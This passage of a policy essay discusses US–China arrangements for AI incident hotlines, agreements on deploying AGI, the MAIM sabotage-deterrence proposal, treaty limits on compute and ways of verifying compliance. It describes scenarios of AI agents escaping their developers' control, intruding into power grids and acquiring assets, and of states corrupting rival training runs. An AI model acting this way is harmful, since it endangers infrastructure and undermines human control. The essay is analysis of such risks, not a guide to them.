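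None of the published accounts of these meetings mentions AI. The memorandum could still be useful for AI incidents that involve weapons. Ruhl (2024) proposed a dedicated line in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* before the governments took up the idea. *Linkpost for an article I wrote for Lawfare today* reproduces two of his scenarios. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and American commanders want the PLA to know that nobody ordered what the drone does next. The Defense Telephone Link already connects the right people for that call, but it only helps if they answer.

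In his other scenario, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is acquiring assets on stock markets and trying to get into infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to act together. A military hotline would help little, because the generals would not know how to stop a commercial system and would have no authority over the company that built it.

### Which office should answer

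No existing office has speed, technical knowledge and authority together. The ratings below are judgements from what is publicly known about each.

| Candidate | Speed | Technical knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two presidents' offices | Good once aides decide to wake the leader | Low | Full |
| Treasury and the vice premier's office | Fair; no known night desk for AI | Low | High |
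| Technical bodies | Potentially very good, with night staff | High | Low |
| The two militaries | Good on the American side, poor on the Chinese | High for weapons, lower for commercial AI | High over their own forces only |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Unknown | Mixed | Potentially high; no clear Chinese counterpart |

Only the presidents can settle the most serious cases, such as an AI system that interferes with nuclear command. They should not receive the first message about anything less serious. A leader who takes a call before his staff understand the incident can only repeat what he has been told or improvise. Leaders also change. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he leaves office in January 2029.

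Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents quickly, but neither could tell whether a list of servers matched a particular company's agents. During a tariff dispute, each might also suspect the other of using an AI emergency for leverage.

The obvious technical office in Washington is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and was made the industry's main government contact for such testing in 2025. Its staff would understand an incident report and know whom to call at each laboratory. But CAISI is not an emergency service, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued November's chip rule. Chinese companies might not want their failures described to CAISI, which published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

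China has no exact counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in 2025, brings together universities, think tanks and laboratories to deal with foreign AI safety institutes. Its members know the subject but have no power over companies. The national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, is probably a better choice for alerts, because it works under the internet regulator that receives China's incident reports and already deals with foreign emergency teams. The nearest American equivalent is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could answer alerts at any hour while CAISI provided the expertise. Paul Triolo told VOA that dedicated technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

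The newest candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, as well as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not mention foreign governments.

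Its charter is closer to what an incident channel needs. The Force will review how the government learns about AI breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton said it would have 120 days to produce a report, which would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The report would be a natural place to name an American contact.

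Clayton himself would be an awkward person to answer the phone. He was a Wall Street lawyer and has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). Chinese officials would also be reporting the weak points of their networks to the head of American intelligence. But unlike every other candidate, he can find out whether an intrusion was a secret American operation. That suggests he should check statements before they go out instead of taking the calls.

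The Force could also help the desk reach companies. Developers that signed Trump's September accord have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz. The desk would call those teams at night. The accord is voluntary, so the desk could not count on every developer having such a team.

### A technical desk and a political desk

The two governments could have engineers exchange facts and officials with access to the presidents discuss intentions, because engineers who can identify the servers used in an intrusion usually do not know whether a government ordered it, and a minister who denies ordering it cannot show that the AI agents involved have stopped.

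Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a similar but larger structure. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff, civilian and military. They would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Existing military lines would handle physical incidents such as the stray drone. Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the maritime agreement, and argue that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks only partly support that argument, since China cancelled them in 2022, although they resumed within two years.

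A full set of subgroups could take years to build, but two desks on each side would be enough to start. Suppose a Chinese grid operator finds an intrusion from American servers at 9 a.m. on a Monday in July, which is 9 p.m. on Sunday in Washington.

| Time after discovery | Technical desks | Political desks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The Chinese desk sends the server addresses and asks whether an American company has lost control of its agents | Both receive a copy, because the case involves a power grid |
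| 1 hour 10 minutes | The American desk confirms receipt and says it is checking | No approval needed |
| 1–4 hours | American staff call the night contact at each large developer | Treasury wakes the White House; Clayton's office checks for secret operations |
| 4 hours | A developer recognises the servers and shuts its agents down | Washington prepares a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion |
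| 5 hours | The American desk sends the list of affected accounts | Bessent gives the statement to He Lifeng |
| Following days | Engineers compare logs and correct the first report | Officials decide whether the presidents need to speak |

This case is optimistic. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI needed days to work out that its own agents were responsible, whereas the developer here takes three hours because someone has sent it the addresses. If no developer recognised the addresses, the American desk could say only that it was still looking. Even that reply would help, because Chinese officials would know that someone had read their question.

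The procedure would fail without two rules. The technical staff must be able to confirm receipt without permission, or they will have the same problem as the PLA. They must also be able to wake officials on the political desk at any hour, so that an engineer who sees a threat to a power grid does not lose the night searching for a senior official who will listen.

Engineers who talk every month may also become too frank, so the political desk should approve in advance a list of what they may send.

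### Would Beijing pick up?

Many Americans who have dealt with China's military expect any new line to fail like the old ones, because they think Chinese leaders regard answering as a concession. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, commenting on a thread by Crabtree (2023), wrote that China thinks guardrails encourage American aggressiveness and would rather have no de-escalation mechanisms. This is an outsider's reading in a social media post, but a serious argument supports it. American surveillance planes fly near China's coast, and Beijing wants the flights to stop. A hotline that made collisions less dangerous would also make the flights less risky for Washington, which gives Beijing a reason not to answer.

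This logic is weaker for AI accidents. Chinese planes do not routinely patrol the coast of California, but Chinese AI agents could get into American networks as easily as American agents could get into Chinese ones, so both governments would have something to explain. Most known incidents have involved American systems, so the early warnings would mostly go to Beijing, which would give up little by receiving them and could use them to protect Chinese networks.

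Some of this logic still applies. If Chinese leaders want the United States to slow its AI development, they might prefer accidents to remain frightening, much as they prefer surveillance flights to remain risky. Trump believes they want to stop American progress. But under that policy, a Chinese hospital or power grid could stay offline longer because nobody read a message.

China's recent behaviour also counts against the objection. It reportedly proposed the military memorandum, and at the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgements, according to Global Times. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing now sees some value in such lines, but much weaker evidence that anyone will answer during a dispute. China gives up nothing by asking for a hotline when relations are good, and the several lines that already existed in 2022 did not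 help.

A commenter on the forum version of *Call me, maybe?* says the leaders' own line may be the first to go unanswered, because governments sometimes stop talking to make a point and answering the hotline would undermine it. The commenter thinks having different channels reduces this risk. In the AI case, CNCERT could confirm receipt of a server list without anyone in Beijing having to announce that talks had resumed. If Beijing would not accept even that, a third government could carry the message, but this would be slower and that government would also learn about the accident.

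The two sides could also agree in writing that confirming receipt does not mean accepting the sender's explanation or giving up a protest. Chinese leaders could still override this rule, but they would have less reason to. If the Chinese desk stopped answering test messages in monthly drills after a new round of chip controls, American officials would know they needed to find another route before an emergency.

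## What the two governments could agree about deploying AGI

An incident channel is for AI systems that go wrong, so it doesn't help when a system does what its owner wants. If an American company built and deployed AGI without an accident, American officials would have nothing to report. Chinese leaders might still be more alarmed than after any break-in, because they would have to guess what the US government meant to do with such a lead. Americans would face the same question if a Chinese company built AGI first.

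### Why a rival's success is frightening

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that what political scientists call a commitment problem can lead two states to fight even when both would prefer a deal. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise to hold back later, so its rival may attack while it still can.

To see when that happens, suppose the two countries now have equal influence, 50 points each. If the United States gets AGI first and exploits it freely, China's share falls to 20. China could try to sabotage the American project, at a cost to itself of 15. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would work and restore the balance, and *q* the chance that an American promise not to exploit the lead would hold. These numbers are invented, but with them China can expect:

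- 20 + 30*q* if it waits;
- 20 + 30*s* − 15 if it tries sabotage.

Sabotage is the better choice when its chance of success, *s*, exceeds the promise's chance of holding, *q*, by more than 0.5. If Chinese leaders give the promise a 20% chance of holding, they will attack only if they think sabotage is more than 70% likely to work. If they give it a 50% chance, they gain nothing by attacking even if sabotage is certain to succeed. Washington's promise could therefore prevent an attack even if Beijing did not fully trust it.

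A lot also depends on how much AGI would change. If it spread slowly through the economy and cut China's share only to 45, sabotage would never be worth 15 points. Trump encourages the more frightening belief that AGI would change a great deal. He said "whoever wins AI, wins" on 13 September, two months before he said the same of SI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

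### Five understandings, from weakest to strongest

| Understanding | What each government promises | What the other side must be able to see | What tempts a government to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared description of the risk | To work from one written account of AGI and its dangers | Only the text | It can describe the dangers so that only the rival has to change |
| Advance notice | To tell the other side before a major system goes into use | Whether the system is already in use, including inside a company | A warning gives the rival time to steal or sabotage the system |
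| Assurances about military use | Not to use a lead for certain attacks, such as attacks on nuclear command systems | Military plans and operations, which are mostly secret | The larger the lead, the less the rival can do in return |
| Conditions before release | To hold a system back until it passes agreed tests | The results, and proof that the company tested the system it released | Delay costs money and perhaps the lead |
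| Joint limits on development | Not to train systems or do research beyond an agreed point | Chips, data centres and what researchers are working on | A secret project gains most when the rival has stopped |

The two governments have avoided the hardest part of a shared description, which is listing the risks they don't share. Before the New York talks, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Criminals with powerful hacking tools are a risk to both countries, but an American breakthrough is a risk to China and, in Trump's view, a victory for the United States. An honest description would have to list both kinds of risk. It should also specify what a system can do, such as carry out most AI research without human direction, because the two sides could argue for years about the word "AGI".

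Missile tests offer a good precedent for giving advance notice of AGI deployment. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. China also gave the United States some warning before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But other countries can detect a missile launch, so a government gains little by hiding one, whereas a company could use AGI inside its own laboratory for months, perhaps to design a better version, before any outsider noticed. Notice of public releases alone would give Beijing little information beyond what was already in the news.

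Advance notice could even provoke an attack. In the example above, suppose Chinese leaders give the American promise a 20% chance of holding and think sabotage is 60% likely to work. They need a 70% chance of success to attack, so they wait. If a month's warning helps their hackers prepare and raises the chance of success to 80%, they attack. Notice is therefore safer if it comes with a believable assurance, or if it is given after the company has secured the system against theft and tampering.

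Military assurances address China's fear most directly. The commitment to human control would not, because a president could still order an AI-assisted attack that disarmed a rival. A specific assurance would be more useful than a general promise of peace. Each government could promise, for example, not to use AI to disable the other's nuclear command systems or hunt down its missile submarines. If those forces survived, breaking the other promises would still be dangerous for either government. Washington could also offer China a lasting share of AGI's benefits, such as access to medical research. In the example, anything that left China expecting more than 35 points would make sabotage a bad choice, even if it were certain to succeed.

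In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused intrusive inspections. It tested its own bomb three years later. A country with AGI could make a similar offer and be refused on similar grounds.

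Of the five possible agreements, conditions before release are the closest to the current official talks. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be much weaker than a condition, because a government could describe its tests at a meeting and let a company release an untested model the next day without breaking any promise. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Conditions on release would also not cover systems that a company keeps for its own use, unless the two governments defined "release" to include them.

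Joint limits would be the most far-reaching agreement. Because neither side would have AGI, they would address both accidents and the fear of a rival's success. They would also require the most trust, so their supporters have had to think hardest about cheating.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Some strategists think fear of sabotage could restrain both countries without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

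Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects. If one seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else, the other country can secretly corrupt the training run. If that fails, it can openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort it can bomb the building. Because both governments know this, neither tries to gain such control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

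That premise is plausible, and it matches the example above. But deterrence has to work on the country that is ahead. Suppose the United States would get 80 points from an undisturbed AGI project, 50 from holding back, and 25 if China wrecked the project. It holds back only if it thinks China is more than 55% likely to attack and succeed. If it thinks China's threat is 60% likely to be serious and Chinese hackers would be 80% likely to succeed, the chance of a successful attack is only 48%, so it goes ahead. China then has to choose between attacking and backing down.

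Most of the criticism concerns what goes into that percentage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI development is hard for outsiders to see and has no obvious point at which a rival should act. A victim may also struggle to identify who sabotaged its project, and may be unable to retaliate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether governments would carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the scheme depends on each country seeing the other's progress, which is harder than its designers admit.

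These critics are right that a government could easily act too late or too early. An intelligence analyst looking at a data centre cannot tell whether the next model will be slightly better or decisive. Officials expecting sabotage could also mistake an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face for the start of it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if laboratories were very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, since only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Yet laboratories need those defences to keep criminals from stealing their models.

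Hendrycks and his co-authors have a partial answer. They want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. These steps would help, but each is an agreement between the two countries, or close to one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as one possible future and likewise asks which agreements could make it more stable. Wildeford says it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is quite strong as a prediction that rivals will be tempted to attack each other's projects, but much weaker as a plan, because it depends on much of the transparency a treaty would need while leaving each side free to attack.

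MAIM also does little to help a country whose own AI escapes control before a rival notices. Wang himself now seems more worried about losing control of AI. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted by VOA, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, and he opposed any "handover" of society to AI.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

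Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slowed down. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he wants independent safety evaluators to work inside AI companies, leading developers to coordinate on safety standards, and governments to cooperate internationally. He does not want to stop development altogether. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his broader call for caution.

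*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by AI company employees, has almost the same title. Employees would matter to any such plan because they are often the first to know if a laboratory breaks a commitment.

Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Yet he accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Describing Beijing's perspective to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants help with safety while withholding computing power.

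The plan makes more sense in stages. A leading country can use some of its lead to work on safety without anyone's permission. If the United States is 12 months ahead and its companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, American developers would have 24 months to improve their safety methods and negotiate before China catches up. On this view, chip controls make the slowdown possible by protecting the lead.

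That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Trump claims a lead of at least a year, but it may be shorter. If it is only four months, China would catch up in eight months. But Chinese companies may slow down too if they partly depend on copying American work. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

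The weakness in Amodei's argument is that near the end of the two years, American leaders would have to speed up again or accept a tie, while Chinese leaders would have had no reason to stop. Offering to relax chip controls would give Beijing a reason to accept limits that Washington could check, but American officials have kept the controls out of the talks. Amodei also has a stake in the controls, since his company competes with the Chinese developers they hold back. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it helps explain why Beijing received it so badly.

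### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out how a full halt to work towards superintelligence could operate, starting with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and put smaller ones under supervision. Owners would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and let inspectors monitor it. Governments would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

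The draft's limits are strict. The threshold in California's safety law is 100 times higher, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times the draft's ceiling. The draft would let people keep using existing systems that are safe.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to do 10^24 calculations, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore someone with a few chips and concentrate on finding clusters of hundreds or thousands.

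The ban on research is harder to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but researchers may need only a whiteboard to work out a good idea. The plan still needs the ban, because otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power as methods improved. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months. At that rate, after two years developers could do with 10^24 calculations what takes 8 × 10^24 today.

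The MIRI team calls the thresholds in its draft treaty guesses and compares the draft to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison works for inspections but less well for what each treaty requires of its members. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons and required the others not to build any, whereas the MIRI draft would require the most from the two countries that are furthest ahead. China also did not join the nuclear treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and an AI treaty could not wait that long for one of its two main members.

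Governments are far from this, and none is known to have adopted either of two earlier treaty drafts as its position. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of the two, proposed a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of computing power, borrowing from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the racing example from the first section, both sides would want such a limit only if they thought a disaster would be very harmful.

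A strength of the MIRI draft is that it addresses each country's fear that the other will succeed in building AGI. If both stopped, neither would have to trust the other with it. But each would be more tempted to cheat than under any weaker understanding, because a country that secretly continued could pull ahead while its rival stood still. The draft's value therefore depends on how well its inspections can detect cheating.

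### What American players do in RAND's exercises

RAND simulates AGI crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Players act as the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser presents a crisis that also shows where AI may be heading. The players work out what it means and recommend what the government should do.

RAND's Rich Girven reported that the team had run 52 of these sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session lasted two hours, and the total came to more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

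The scenarios in the *Infinite Potential* papers differ widely. The name of one, Two Moonshots, suggests rival all-out efforts to build AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the four runs of Robot Insurgency that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise, the players face a global cyber incident. Viral Uplift involves a biological danger, and its players' proposals included ways to track the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

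The United States could carry out most of these proposals alone. They would still help with an agreement, because a government that can track the spread of AI capabilities can also notice some kinds of cheating. But they are weak evidence of which understanding China would accept, because the players represent only the American side and two hours is short for a negotiation.

A more useful exercise for the AI Dialogue would have Chinese and American players respond to the same announcement, for example that a company in one country will switch on AGI in 30 days. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams already put people from both countries on the same side in their war games, so they could try this without waiting for officials. They could vary the assurances in the announcement and see which versions led players to choose sabotage.

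### How each side could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues survey six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three, which include whistleblower programmes, depend on people. The researchers conclude that states could eventually check compliance without exposing each other's secrets, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology.

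The table below covers these approaches and some older methods. The last column is a judgement from public information.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Ready |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects and plans | Ready, but neither side will want to reveal its evidence |
| Whistleblowers | What a laboratory is really working on | Partly ready in the United States, where California protects some of them; China has no known equivalent for AI |
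| Interviews and inspections | Staff accounts, and the number and type of chips in a building | Possible now if both governments consent, which neither has |
| Chip location checks | Whether chips are where their owner says | Early versions exist |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Which jobs a chip has run | Partly built, but unproven against a state that has the chip in its hands |

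Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. But satellite images show only the building and its cooling equipment. The same chips can answer customers' questions and, hours later, train a forbidden model, so inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for, and the methods for checking this are the least ready.

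They would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. Nvidia developed software in 2025 that can help show which country its chips are in. That summer, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. If Chinese officials worry about an American chip they chose to buy, they will worry much more about a monitoring device that American negotiators ask them to install. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the device together and be free to take samples apart. American export records will also become less useful as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

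Whistleblowers and spies can find things that sensors would miss, but they may find them very late. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A warning that arrived 17 years late would be useless if AI keeps improving at anything like its current pace.

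Combining several imperfect methods helps a good deal. If each of the six approaches independently had a 30% chance of catching a secret project, together they would catch it 88% of the time. The three that rely on people would catch it only 66% of the time, so the missing technology matters. These figures are optimistic, because a government that hid a site well might defeat several methods at once.

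The governments could start with the understandings that need the least checking. A shared description needs none, and a promise to give notice of public model releases needs little, because journalists would quickly spot a release made without it. Both sides could also fund the development of monitoring devices, which would take time even if the presidents changed their minds about limits tomorrow. The MIRI agenda similarly argues for building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, before anyone decides to use it.

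### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump rejects any brake on American development. On 24 September, before his summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also", according to Bloomberg remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was more cautious in Shenzhen, where VOA reported him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and saying "we have to watch it". He then told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. His remarks leave room for a shared description, notice of some kind and perhaps light conditions before release, but very little for a limit on training.

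Other Americans want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. This is one member's view, and Congress has passed no such law.

Trump was right that Beijing did not want a slowdown, but he left out that Xi wanted safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged them at the White House the same day, while Trump resisted curbs. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The ministry wants development to be "open and inclusive". Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

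China regulates AI strictly at home. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Chinese leaders treat domestic rules and international competition as separate matters and are not inclined to accept outside limits on development. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. These are mostly domestic threats to the Chinese state, and Beijing can manage them without an agreement with Washington.

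Beijing's response to a different proposal is harder to predict. Amodei's essay called for both a slower pace and continued restrictions on China, so Chinese officials would probably have rejected it whatever they thought of slowing down. An American offer of equal limits on both countries would better test whether Beijing is willing to slow down, but no US administration has made one.

The two governments have said very little about AGI. China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said in April 2023 that the country should pay attention to developing general AI and guard against the risks. This was an instruction about Chinese policy and didn't address what China would do if another country developed it first. American statements are hard to interpret because "super intelligence" now covers every kind of AI, so an official who praises it may be talking about chatbots.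 Neither government's September text mentions AGI, and neither government is known to have said publicly how it would respond if the other developed it.

No official round is publicly known to have discussed deploying AGI. The two sides talked about misuse and American restrictions in Geneva, and about incident alerts in New York. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the exchange promised for November to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Even if that is right, accounts of the meeting mention human control and regulation but not what either country would do with AGI. Officials may have gone further in private. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing guardrails even while Trump publicly rejected them.

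Bessent's planned exchange on testing would be the easiest place to raise the subject, because both sides will already be talking about what happens before a release. A Chinese official could ask what Washington would do if an American model passed every safety test and was far better than anything in China, and Bessent could ask He Lifeng the same question about a Chinese model. Neither side would need to reveal anything about how such a model works.
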